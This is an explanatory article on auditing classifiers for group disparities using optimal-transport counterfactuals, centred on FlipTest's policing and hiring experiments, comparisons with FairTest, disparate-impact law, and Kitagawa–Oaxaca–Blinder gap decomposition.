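# Auditing a classifier for group disparities with optimal-transport counterfactuals

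## How matching two groups' distributions yields a counterfactual

A classifier is a rule that uses a person's features, such as income or years of experience, to make one of two decisions, like hire or reject. Auditors check classifiers for group disparities by comparing decisions across groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Gaspard Monge posed its first problem in 1781.

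*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) combined optimal transport with counterfactual auditing. An auditor treats each group as a cloud of points, with one axis per feature, and matches the two clouds so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Each person then has a counterpart in the other group, and the auditor can compare the classifier's decisions for the two. If the groups are women and men, this gives a kind of answer to how the classifier would treat these women if they had the features of men.

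### Changing one field in the record

Changing "female" to "male" in a rejected job applicant's record and rerunning the classifier can reveal only direct use of sex. If the decision stays the same, the classifier may still be relying on other features that carry much of the same information. In one example from *FlipTest*, a hiring rule receives only hair length and work experience. Both features differ between men and women, so the rule can use hair length as a stand-in for sex even though there is no sex field to change. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such stand-ins redundant encodings. Because of them, deleting the protected attribute, known as "fairness through unawareness", doesn't work.

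The edited record can also describe a person with a very unlikely combination of traits. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who reasons that as a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. They estimate a transport map from the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women and apply it to "Bob", who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. His counterpart is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg, which is realistic for a woman. Realism matters for the audit because a classifier's output on a point unlike anything in its training data may be close to arbitrary.

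*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) distinguishes two readings of "had this person been of the other sex". One holds everything else equal, while the other, *mutatis mutandis*, lets the features correlated with sex change along with it. Transport implements the *mutatis mutandis* reading, but only statistically. Bob's counterpart is not a prediction of what would have happened to Bob had his sex been different, and Black and colleagues say they are not trying to show that sex caused a decision. An auditor who wants to show that needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises.

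### Comparing rates

The more common kind of audit compares the rates of favourable decisions between groups instead of examining individuals. Let h(x) = 1 if the classifier gives a favourable decision to someone with features x, and h(x) = 0 otherwise. Demographic parity holds when the average of h is the same in both groups. US regulators of employment use a looser standard, the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats parity as a stricter form of that rule. A firm that hires 45% of male applicants and 36% of female applicants just satisfies the four-fifths rule but misses parity by nine percentage points.

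Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor of default if the groups default at different rates. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires both groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the same approval rate among applicants who would default.

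Both criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that anyone who knows the decisions, the outcomes and the group memberships can compute them without the features. That makes them easy to apply to a secret scoring system, but a nine-point gap doesn't show which applicants it affects or how they differ from the people who were treated better. Matching people by their features is a way to find out.

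### Maps, couplings and the cheapest match

Let P be the distribution of features in the source group, the group whose members the auditor moves, and let Q be the target distribution, where they have to end up. A transport map T sends each x to a counterpart T(x) so that the results follow Q. This is a strict requirement. For every region B of feature space, the share of the source group that T sends into B must equal the share that Q places there:

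Q(B) = P(T⁻¹(B))

where T⁻¹(B) is the set of people whom T sends into B.

Usually a great many maps satisfy this. The Monge problem is to find the one with the lowest average cost, and the standard cost is squared distance:

minimise E‖X − T(X)‖² over all maps T that carry P to Q.

Black and colleagues argue that a difference in treatment is suspicious only between people who are otherwise similar. If a firm hires a man with 20 years of relevant experience over a woman with none, the difference in experience explains the decision, and an auditor learns little about discrimination. The auditor therefore uses the matching with the lowest total cost, which makes the pairs as similar as possible. The cost function defines similarity, and someone has to choose it. Black and colleagues use the square of the summed absolute differences between features, and say that their method works with any cost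 function suited to the setting.

Monge's problem can lack a solution for silly reasons. Suppose there are five women and four men. Each woman carries a fifth of her group's weight, each man carries a quarter of his, and no sum of fifths makes a quarter, so no map exists at all. In the 1940s Leonid Kantorovich got around this by letting a point split among several destinations, as *From Knothe's rearrangement to Brenier's optimal transport map* (2012) recounts. In place of a map the Kantorovich problem has a coupling, or transport plan: a joint distribution π over pairs (x, y) whose x-values follow P and whose y-values follow Q. Some coupling always exists, since pairing everyone at random is one. The lowest achievable cost defines the 2-Wasserstein distance between the groups:

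W₂(P, Q)² = min E‖X − Y‖² over all couplings of P and Q.

For finite samples this is a linear programme, with one unknown for each possible pair.

When does the best coupling turn out to be a map after all? Yann Brenier's theorem gives the standard answer for squared distance. If P has a density, meaning that no single point carries a lump of weight, and both distributions have finite variance, then there is exactly one optimal map, and it has the form

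T = ∇φ, for some convex function φ.

Here φ is a bowl-shaped surface over feature space, and each person's counterpart is given by the slope of the bowl at that person's position. Convexity prevents the slopes from reversing. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) states this as an inequality that holds for any two people x and y:

(T(x) − T(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0.

The difference between two people and the difference between their counterparts never point in opposing directions. With several features, this requirement is weaker than Brenier's condition, because some maps satisfy it without being the gradient of any function.

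De Lara and colleagues combine the theorem with Robert McCann's result that any map that carries P to Q and is the gradient of a convex function is the optimal map. An auditor who can guess a candidate map can therefore confirm that it is optimal by checking these two properties, without solving a minimisation problem. An affine map Ax + b passes the convexity check whenever A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which is how the closed formula for two Gaussian groups is derived.

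A real sample consists of point masses, so Brenier's theorem describes the populations it was drawn from rather than the sample itself. The auditor solves the Kantorovich problem on the sample.

### Five women and five men

With one feature, matching the two groups' distributions reduces to sorting. Suppose a classifier selects job applicants with at least five years of experience, and five women and five men apply. The table lists each group from least to most experienced and pairs the woman and man at each rank.

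| Rank | Woman's years | Her decision | Counterpart's years | His decision | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | reject | 2 | reject | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | reject | 5 | hire | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | reject | 6 | hire | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | hire | 9 | hire | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | hire | 10 | hire | 4 |

The total cost is 22, the average is 4.4, and W₂ is the square root of that, about 2.1 years. No other matching is cheaper. To see why, take any two women with x₁ < x₂ and two men with y₁ < y₂, and suppose that a matching crosses them, pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁. Uncrossing the pairs lowers the total squared distance by

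2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁),

which is positive. So any matching with a crossing can be improved, and the one matching with no crossings is the sorted one. (The square matters. With plain absolute distance, matching the women with 3 and 4 years to the men with 5 and 6 costs four years in total whether or not the pairs cross.)

For large populations, matching people by rank means matching them by quantile. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) writes the map as T = F₁⁻¹ ∘ F₀, where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of the source and target groups. A woman at the 30th percentile of women gets the value at the 30th percentile of men. The groups can also differ in size. With five women and four men, the least experienced woman is matched entirely to the least experienced man, and the next woman is matched to him with probability 1/4 and to the second man with probability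 3/4.

Sorting is also fast. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) gives on the order of n log n steps for n people, compared with n³ log n for a general transport problem.

With several features, the optimal map has to match their joint distribution, which accounts for most of the method's difficulty. Matching ranks in each feature separately reproduces each feature's distribution but can get the combinations wrong. De Lara and colleagues point out that, on the body measurements, this produces counterfactual women whose height and weight don't go together the way real women's do.

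### The average change is the same for every map

In the table, the classifier hires two of the five women and four of their five counterparts. The average decision rises by 40 percentage points, which is the gap between the women's and men's hiring rates. Any matching would give the same increase.

The proof takes three lines. Let B be the region of feature space that the classifier accepts, so that h(x) = 1 when x lies in B. The average of h(T(X)) over the source group is the share of people whose counterparts land in B. By the definition of a transport map that share is Q(B), the target's rate of favourable decisions. Subtract the source group's own rate, P(B), and

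E[h(T(X)) − h(X)] = Q(B) − P(B).

Cost appears nowhere in this argument. The same holds for couplings, since the average of h(Y) − h(X) depends only on the distribution of each half of the pair. Three matchings of the same ten applicants show what does vary:

| Matching | Average squared distance | Woman rejected, counterpart hired | Woman hired, counterpart rejected | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
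| Equal ranks | 4.4 | 40% | 0% | +40 points |
| Random pairs | 18.1 | 48% | 8% | +40 points |
| Reversed ranks | 31.6 | 60% | 20% | +40 points |

Under reversed ranks, the woman with eight years of experience is matched to a counterpart with two, so she appears to owe her job to being a woman. She does not appear to under equal ranks, yet both matchings are valid transport maps. In general, if the source group's rate is p and the target's is q, the share of people whose decision differs from their counterpart's can range from |q − p| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Here the range is 40% to 80%, and the table shows both extremes.

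The same argument applies to the features. Every matching of these applicants adds two years of experience on average, because the men average 6.4 years and the women 4.4. The map determines how those changes are distributed among individuals, and therefore which features seem to separate the people whose decisions flip from their counterparts. This is awkward for auditors, because they wanted transport to show them the flips and the features involved, and they could already get the overall change in decisions from the two hiring rates.

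Black and colleagues prove a special case for samples of equal size, where the flips in the two directions are equal in number if and only if demographic parity holds. They state this for the optimal map, but their proof requires only that the map pairs people one to one. De Lara and colleagues prove, for couplings in general, that a classifier satisfies demographic parity if and only if it treats every matched pair alike under at least one coupling. When parity holds, pairing hired women with hired men and rejected women with rejected men gives such a coupling. They warn that a firm could use this for "fair-washing", and conclude that whoever picks the coupling should have to justify it.

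Requiring the optimal map removes most of this freedom, but the choice of cost function restores some of it. Suppose one woman has 2 years of experience and a test score of 60, and another has 6 years and a score of 50. One man has 2 years and a score of 50, and another has 6 years and a score of 60. The classifier again hires anyone with at least five years of experience, so it hires one woman and one man, and parity holds. With scores out of 100, the optimal matching pairs people with equal scores, and both women's decisions differ from their counterparts'. If the scores are rescaled to be out of 10, the optimal matching pairs people with equal experience, and nobody's decision differs. Changing the units of the test score therefore changes the audit's result, even though the applicants and the classifier stay the same.

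One condition for the identity is that the map reaches the target distribution exactly. If an approximate map reaches another distribution Q′ instead, the average change is off by Q′(B) − Q(B), so an auditor should routinely check the map by comparing the average change with the observed gap. Passing this check is necessary but far from sufficient, because the reversed matching also passes it perfectly.

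The other condition is that the classifier's only inputs are the features. If it also takes the protected attribute as an input, the auditor has to decide whether to change that attribute along with the features. Changing both recovers the whole gap, but changing only the features omits the average effect, across the target group, of switching the recorded attribute alone.

For equalized odds, an auditor splits both groups by true outcome and matches people within each part. The identity then applies to each part, so among people who would repay, the average change equals the gap in approval rates.

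### Three meanings of "group counterfactual"

So far, the target Q has been the other group's distribution as observed in the data, so the researcher chooses only how to match people to it. A group counterfactual in this sense is the whole source group after it has been moved to match Q, and the average change in decisions equals the observed gap between the two groups.

The phrase can also mean a group with a changed composition. Suppose a smaller share of one group's loan applicants fall in the high-income band. An analyst can give that group the other group's share of each income band while keeping its own distribution of other features within each band. The analyst builds this unobserved target from observed pieces and chooses which pieces to swap. The identity still holds with the constructed distribution as Q, so the average change is the constructed group's approval rate minus the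 group's actual rate. This change generally differs from the gap between the two real groups, and the difference helps show how much of the gap composition accounts for.

Work on explaining decisions uses "optimal-transport counterfactual" in another sense. *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues, 2026) starts from a group of people whom the classifier rejects and looks for the map that moves them all to accepted points with the least movement overall. The purpose is recourse, finding changes in features that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. The optimisation chooses the target distribution itself instead of taking it from a second group, within limits that the user sets on how far the map may stretch or squeeze the group. Every decision changes from rejection to acceptance, so the average change is always 100 percentage points and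 cannot be used to measure disparity. The auditor instead learns how far each person has to move, and in which features.

*DISCOVER* (2026), in its survey of counterfactual explanations, lists transport between groups, group recourse, and a close relative of recourse in which the user specifies a distribution of model outputs and the method searches for a nearby population that would produce it. These methods share most of their mathematics, so their results are easy to confuse. A map from rejected women to accepted points shows the smallest changes that would get those women hired. It doesn't show how the classifier treats comparable men, because the calculation includes no men.

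## FlipTest: auditing a policing score and a hiring model

Most of the work in a FlipTest audit goes into finding the transport map. Black and colleagues designed the method for people who can query a classifier but can't see inside it. They tested it on a policing score they had deliberately biased and a hiring model trained to select men and women at similar rates. In both cases the audit pointed to the right feature. Readers can also use the published counts to check the maps, and some of the maps perform badly.

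### Learning the map

The auditor starts by choosing a cost function, which here is the squared L1 distance (the square of the summed absolute differences between features). In the policing and hiring tests, Black and colleagues first rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one, so that the choice of units doesn't affect who counts as similar.

Brenier's guarantee of a single best map applies to squared Euclidean distance but not to squared L1 distance. For example, if two women are at (0, 0) and (1, −1) and two men are at (2, 0) and (3, 0), the squared L1 distances total 13 for both ways of pairing them, while the squared Euclidean distances total 9 for one pairing and 11 for the other. Exact ties are unlikely in a real sample, but near-ties can make the pairing sensitive to small changes in the data.

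With the cost fixed, the auditor could use a linear programme to find the exact matching with the lowest total cost. This becomes slow for large groups and gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. Black and colleagues instead train a neural network G, the generator, which takes a woman's features and outputs those of a male counterpart. A second network D, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these generated men from real ones. Two networks trained against each other this way form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

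In the Wasserstein version of a GAN, D gives each record a score, and training pushes the scores of generated records up and those of real records down. The generator then minimises

L_G = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x)),

where both sums run over the n members of the source group, c is the cost and λ is a positive number. The first term falls as the generated men become harder to distinguish from real ones. The second falls as counterparts move closer to the women they came from. An ordinary Wasserstein GAN has only the first term.

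Black and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the optimal map, provided that G reproduces the men's sample exactly. The first term is then the average of D over the real men, which is the same for every such G, so only the cost term is left to minimise, whatever the value of λ.

A trained network never quite meets that condition, so λ sets a trade-off, and the generator can lower its loss by moving people only part of the way to the target. Black and colleagues use λ values between 0.00005 and 0.0005. They choose these by comparing the generated records with real ones, both on individual features and on the correlations between them, and by comparing the map's transport cost with that of an exact matching.

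A counterpart from G is also a synthetic record, not a real man's. The main advantage over editing one field was that the classifier's inputs stayed realistic, and that now depends on how well G has learned the men's distribution.

### Flipsets and the transparency report

The auditor runs the classifier h on each person and on that person's counterpart. The people whose two decisions differ form the flipset, which has a positive and a negative part:

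F⁺ = {x : h(x) = 1 and h(G(x)) = 0}

F⁻ = {x : h(x) = 0 and h(G(x)) = 1}.

The signs refer to the classifier's output, so their meaning depends on what an output of 1 means. In a hiring audit, F⁺ contains the women who got the job while their counterparts did not. In the policing audit, 1 means "high risk", so F⁺ contains the people who fared worse than their counterparts.

With an exact map, the difference in size between the flipsets, divided by the number of people, is the gap in rates, so flipsets of equal size mean demographic parity. The size of each flipset provides information that the gap doesn't. If 1,000 women gain and 1,000 lose relative to their counterparts, parity holds, but the classifier may be treating some kinds of women much worse than others.

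The auditor compares the features of the flipset with those of the whole source group to see who is affected. The auditor also draws up a transparency report to see how these people differ from their counterparts. For each feature, the report gives the average of x − G(x) over the flipset and the average of its sign. The first measures how much people differ from their counterparts, and the second measures how consistent the direction of the difference is. If everyone in the flipset has more arrests than their counterpart, the average sign for arrests is 1. The auditor then ranks the features by the absolute value of each average.

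The classifier affects these rankings only by determining who is in the flipset. A feature with no weight in the classifier can therefore rank high if the two groups differ on it or if the map is inaccurate for that feature.

### False flips and unstable counterparts

Black and colleagues simulated two groups with six features to find out how many flips a learned map produces by mistake. Three features had the same distribution in both groups, and the classifier used only those. The other three differed by two standard deviations on average. The best map does not change the first three features, so every flip in this test is an error. Black and colleagues also trained the classifier on random labels, which gave it a very irregular boundary, so small errors in the map could change a decision more easily.

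Out of 10,000 people, 167 flipped from positive to negative and 148 flipped the other way, about 3% of the people with each original decision. The net change is 19 people, or 0.2 percentage points, so comparing the average change with the true gap of zero would have revealed almost nothing wrong with this map, even though all 315 flips are false.

In a separate test, Black and colleagues compared the GAN's learned map with exact matching by mapping a standard normal distribution to itself, so each point's correct counterpart is itself. They held one point fixed, redrew the rest of two samples of 500 a hundred times, and recorded the point's counterpart each time. Exact matching moved the point (1, 1, …, 1) towards the mean, and moved it further as the number of features grew. For a point at the origin, the exact counterpart varied much more from draw to draw than the GAN's did. Exact matching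 must send each person to one of the sampled points, and with many features there may be no suitable one nearby.

This is a good reason not to trust individual pairs from an exact matching of a few hundred people. But the test slightly favors the GAN, because the correct mapping moves nobody and the cost term in the generator's loss already penalizes movement. A network that generally moved people too little would still do well.

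The policing data show some sign of this. The learned map has an average cost of 1.64, compared with 2.04 for an exact matching of 2,000 people, and no map that reaches the target can have a lower cost than the optimal one. Some of the difference may be due to the sample of 2,000, since matching only sampled points raises the cost, but a map that stops short of the target would also produce it. In the hiring data the two costs are closer, at 2.09 and 2.19.

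### The Chicago Strategic Subject List

The city of Chicago compiled the Strategic Subject List from arrest data to identify people likely to be involved in a violent crime, as victim or perpetrator. It gives each person a risk score from 0 to 500. Black and colleagues used eight features, including age at last arrest, gang affiliation, and numbers of arrests for narcotics and for violent offences. They counted scores above 345 as high risk, which put about 10% of the people in that group.

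Earlier work had found no significant bias in models trained on these data, so they built a classifier with a known bias. It marks a person as high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65,

with both features in standardised units. Narcotics arrests correlate weakly with race (r = 0.12), and Black and colleagues consider them less relevant to violent crime than arrests for violent offences.

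They then mapped 41,560 Black subjects to the distribution of 16,465 white subjects. The classifier marked 3,683 of the Black subjects as high risk, and 1,290 of these (35%) had low-risk counterparts. Of the 37,877 it marked as low risk, only four had high-risk counterparts.

These flips involve 3.1% of all the Black subjects, no larger a share than in the noise check, so the size of the flipset is weak evidence by itself. The direction of the flips is much stronger evidence, because nearly all of them go the same way, while those caused by map errors in the noise check split almost evenly between the two directions.

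The people in the positive flipset were younger than Black subjects in general and had more narcotics arrests. Their gang affiliation, which the classifier doesn't use, was about the same. Narcotics arrests came first in both rankings of the transparency report, so the audit recovered the planted bias. Age has about twice the weight of narcotics arrests in the formula, but it ranked lower because these people differed less from their counterparts in age.

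A second biased classifier shows how the report can mislead. It used age and gave equal weight to narcotics arrests, being a shooting victim and being an assault victim. 1,968 Black subjects flipped from high to low risk, and nobody flipped the other way. The three planted features had the largest average differences, but the most consistent difference was in the trend in recent criminal activity, which the classifier gave no weight.

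This trend is also the feature with the worst fit in the map's published checks. Its generated and real cumulative distributions differ by up to 14 percentage points, compared with about five for age. An investigator who started from the consistency ranking would have looked first at a feature the classifier ignores, and the difference that ranked it first could be an error in the map.

For the equalized-odds version, Black and colleagues split both groups by the original risk score and trained a separate map for each part. Among people whose true label was low risk, 499 of the 5,002 Black subjects marked high risk had low-risk counterparts, and nobody flipped the other way. Narcotics arrests again came first in both rankings.

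Among people whose true label was high risk, labels flipped in both directions. Of the 1,568 Black subjects marked as high risk, 216 had white counterparts marked as low risk, while 102 of the 3,767 Black subjects marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. Black and colleagues attribute the 102 flips to age. This part of the data included only 629 white subjects, all quite young, and 5,335 Black subjects with a wider range of ages. A transport map has to reproduce the target distribution, here that of the white subjects, so it paired some older Black subjects with young white counterparts, whom the classifier marked as high risk because of their age. These pairs are poor matches, and the flips mostly show how heavily the classifier relies on age.

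(These counts don't fit the earlier test. Together, 5,002 and 1,568 make 6,570 Black subjects marked as high risk, where the first test had 3,683. The paper gives no explanation, so the percentages in the equalized-odds test deserve some caution.)

### A hiring model with nearly equal rates

The hiring example, based on hair length and work experience, uses simulated data from Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) in which men tend to have more experience and shorter hair. Black and colleagues trained a linear model with a method by Zafar and colleagues (2017) that brings men's and women's hiring rates closer together. Lipton and colleagues had already shown that the model does this by rewarding long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women.

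On a test set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when Black and colleagues mapped the women to the men, 715 women were rejected while their male counterparts were hired, and 1,215 were hired while their counterparts were rejected. These 1,930 flips make up 19% of the women, about six times the share in the noise check. A three-point gap requires only about 300 flips.

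The transparency report separates the two flipsets clearly:

| Women | Work experience, compared with counterparts | Hair length, compared with counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 715 rejected, counterpart hired | 1.3 standard deviations less | 0.5 standard deviations longer |
| 1,215 hired, counterpart rejected | 0.6 standard deviations less | 1.6 standard deviations longer |

The model's weights are 1.4 for hair length and 1.2 for experience. Multiplying them by the differences in the table shows that the rejected women scored about 0.9 below their counterparts, entirely because of experience, while the hired women scored about 1.5 above theirs, entirely because of hair length. Few people would object to an employer preferring experience, but a preference based on hair length is hard to defend. Black and colleagues suggest that this apparently fair model may discriminate against some men.

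It also harms some women. The women in the rejected flipset had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, so the model turned down relatively experienced women while hiring others with longer hair.

### What the net flips reveal about the map

The hiring flipsets differ in size by 500 women, or five percentage points, but the real gap in hiring rates is about three points. Rounding can't explain this, because two rates that round to 27% and 30% differ by at most four points. The model must be hiring about 25% of the generated men, compared with 27% of real men, so the map doesn't accurately reproduce the distribution of real men.

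A two-point mismatch means that, on balance, about 200 of the 10,000 counterparts got the wrong decision. The mismatch doesn't show which ones, and there may be many more because errors in opposite directions cancel. An error of this size doesn't change the main finding, since adding 200 to the smaller flipset or removing 200 from the larger one would still leave both well above the level of the noise check.

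Training a second map in the opposite direction gives another check. Exact maps from women to men and from men to women would pair the same people and imply the same gap. Black and colleagues trained a men-to-women map for the hiring data and found 774 pairs in which only the man was hired and 1,075 in which only the woman was. (Their appendix swaps the labels of these flipsets, and the counts here follow the main text.) The net difference is 301, or three percentage points, which matches the real gap. The men-to-women map therefore seems better, although the main results use the women-to-men map.

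They made the same comparison for Chicago and judged the maps consistent, on the basis of the raw counts: 1,290 high-risk Black subjects with low-risk white counterparts in one direction, and 815 low-risk white subjects with high-risk Black counterparts in the other. But there are two and a half times as many Black subjects as white ones, so the shares are what should agree. Dividing the net flips by the size of the group being moved gives the following gaps, in percentage points:

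| Test | Gap measured | Main map | Reverse map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, everyone | Black minus white high-risk rate | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Chicago, true label low risk | Black minus white high-risk rate | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Chicago, true label high risk | Black minus white high-risk rate | 2.1 | about −30 |
| Hiring | Women's minus men's hiring rate | 5.0 | 3.0 |

In the third row, the two maps lead to different conclusions about which group the classifier marks as high risk more often. Black and colleagues warn that they had too few white subjects there to learn a good map, and the result seems unusable. In the first row, Black subjects fare worse under both maps, but the gap is smaller under the main map. That would make sense if the main map does not fully reach the target distribution, as its low transport cost suggested.

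An auditor could settle all this without a map by running the classifier on the real white subjects and counting how many it marks as high risk. The paper doesn't report that count for Chicago.

### The same data under FairTest

FairTest, by Tramèr and colleagues (2017), is an older method that also looks for disparities within subgroups. It uses a decision tree to divide people by their features and reports the subgroups in which the classifier's output correlates most strongly with the protected attribute. Everyone in a subgroup has similar features, so FairTest compares similar people in a more literal sense than FlipTest does.

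Black and colleagues built an example in which the two methods disagree. The only feature is the number of prior arrests, which averages three in group A and one in group B. The classifier marks people with no arrests as low risk and people with two or more as high risk, and it decides at random for people with exactly one.

FairTest found an overall correlation of 0.25 to 0.29 between the classifier's output and group membership, but the correlation was weaker in every subgroup it examined. That makes sense because the classifier treats people with the same number of arrests alike. FlipTest matches people by their position within their own group, so many people in A with two to four arrests get counterparts in B with only one. The paper mistakenly swaps the groups when it describes this example. Out of 10,000 people in A, 2,572 flipped from high to low risk and nobody flipped the other way.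 All 2,572 had more arrests than their counterparts, by 1.44 on average.

The classifier marks 65.6% of group A and 37.5% of group B as high risk, so an exact map would produce about 2,810 net flips. The learned map produces roughly 240 fewer, a larger shortfall than sampling error would normally explain. The GAN seems to have moved people too little, even with a single feature, where sorting gives the exact map.

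The pattern was similar in the Chicago data. FairTest detected a disparity for the Black population as a whole, but it used narcotics arrests to help define only one of the eight subgroups it listed. When it compares people with similar numbers of narcotics arrests, a bias that works through differences in those numbers largely disappears.

The better comparison depends on whether the feature can justify a difference in treatment. Black and colleagues accept that comparing people with similar numbers of arrests makes sense if prior arrests predict reoffending. But if a feature has nothing to do with the decision, comparing people who are similar on it hides the problem. The auditor can't settle this from the data and needs someone who knows the job or the crime statistics.

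### The legal weight of a flip

In a first draft, Black and colleagues described the flipset as people "who were harmed" because of their group membership. They changed this to "may be harmed" in the final version, which is more accurate. A person can be in the flipset because of an error in the map, or because the map had to pair them with someone quite different. Even a flip between two well-matched people can have a good explanation, such as a real difference in experience.

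US employment law allows for such explanations. It distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more often than another. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. In the hiring example, the employer might be able to justify the weight on experience this way, but almost certainly not the weight on hair length. The statistical evidence in a disparate-impact case normally rests on selection rates, which can be calculated without a transport map. The flipset and the transparency report are more useful for finding the features that the employer will have to justify.

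The US government has recently turned against disparate impact as a legal theory. According to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). The Justice Department has since argued that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, although HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the department would still allow disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The 1991 statute remains in force, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact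 claims themselves.

EU law calls the same thing indirect discrimination, and the claimant doesn't have to show intent. Under Directive 2000/43/EC on race and Directive 2006/54/EC on sex, an employer may not use a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### Criticism and related audits since 2025

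No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply FlipTest itself. Researchers have mostly criticised its map or used the idea for something else. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* calls the multivariate map "both complicated to estimate, and hard to interpret", and the uneven results from the GANs support the first complaint. As for the second, an auditor can explain a match on one feature as "the same percentile in the other group", but has no equally simple explanation for a match on eight features. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* develops an alternative that moves one feature at a time, in the order of a causal graph. Each step is then an ordinary match by percentile, but the auditor has to supply the graph.

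*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the matching to train models instead of auditing them. It penalises a model for the average difference between its predictions for matched people. If the predictions are yes-or-no decisions, this average is the share of people in either flipset, so the hiring model would score 19% although its rates differ by only three points. The paper proves that any transport map can be the basis for a model with equal rates, but a badly chosen map can lead to an unreasonable model. Models trained with the optimal map between the groups' features treated subgroups more evenly, while those trained with a map that also takes outcomes into account made more accurate predictions.

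The most similar recent method for hiring, presented in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), does not use optimal transport. Barach divides the features by hand into merit features and proxies for protected attributes. The audit then resets the proxies to the advantaged group's values, keeps the merit features fixed, and checks which decisions change. In census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership.

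That figure is less informative than it seems, because Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose rejection the same reset would reverse. The method needs only two queries per person and no GAN. But it goes back to editing fields in a record, which can produce unrealistic combinations, and it finds only the proxies the auditor has thought to list. Correcting the flagged decisions still left the selection rates too far apart for the four-fifths rule, which Barach attributes to merit features that correlate with the protected attributes.

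## Giving one group the other's composition: splitting an approval gap

An auditor can calculate what one group's approval rate would be if it had the other group's mix of features but each kind of applicant kept its current approval rate. The change from the group's actual rate is the composition part of the gap, which comes from differences like those in Barach's merit features. The rest is the treatment part, which arises when the same kind of applicant has different approval rates in the two groups.

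This calculation is much older than fairness auditing. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare rates, such as the death rates of two populations with different age structures. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wages based on linear regression. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, report that neither Oaxaca nor Blinder knew of Kitagawa's paper, and that the combined name "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder" has mostly caught on since 2020.

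### An 18-point gap

Suppose a lender records whether each loan applicant has a junior or a senior job.

| | Junior share | Senior share | Junior approval rate | Senior approval rate | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 80% | 20% | 25% | 60% | 32% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Give group 0 the other group's mix of jobs and leave its own approval rates alone. Its overall rate becomes

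0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 60% = 42.5%.

The rise from 32% to 42.5% is 10.5 points of composition. The remaining 7.5 points are treatment.

The auditor could just as well change the approval rates first. If group 0 keeps its own mix but gets group 1's rates, its overall rate is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

Now treatment accounts for 6 points and composition for 12.

The answers differ because a senior job raises the approval rate by 35 points in group 0 and by 40 in group 1. Moving 30% of the group from junior to senior jobs therefore adds 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points at group 0's rates, but 0.3 × 40 = 12 at group 1's. This 1.5-point difference arises only because the groups differ in both their job mix and their approval rates. If senior applicants in group 1 had an approval rate of 65%, a senior job would add 35 points in both groups and the order would make no difference.

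The Oaxaca–Blinder version gets the same numbers from two regression lines. In each group s, fit the approval rate as aₛ + bₛx, where x is 1 for a senior job and 0 for a junior one, and let x̄ₛ be the group's average of x. Then

gap = b₀(x̄₁ − x̄₀) + [(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)x̄₁].

The first term is composition, and the bracket is treatment. Using b₁ in the first term and x̄₀ in the bracket gives the other order. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this matches Kitagawa's method exactly when the outcome is yes or no, every feature is categorical, and the regression is ordinary least squares. The regression version can also handle features like income, but in its basic form it assumes each extra dollar has the same effect, which describes many classifiers poorly.

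Kitagawa dealt with the order problem by averaging. Her formula weights each difference in job shares by the two groups' average approval rate in that job, which gives 11.25 points for composition and 6.75 for treatment. Her three-part version gives 10.5 points for composition, 6 for treatment and 1.5 for their interaction. Both versions need only shares and rates, so an auditor can apply them to a published table without individual records.

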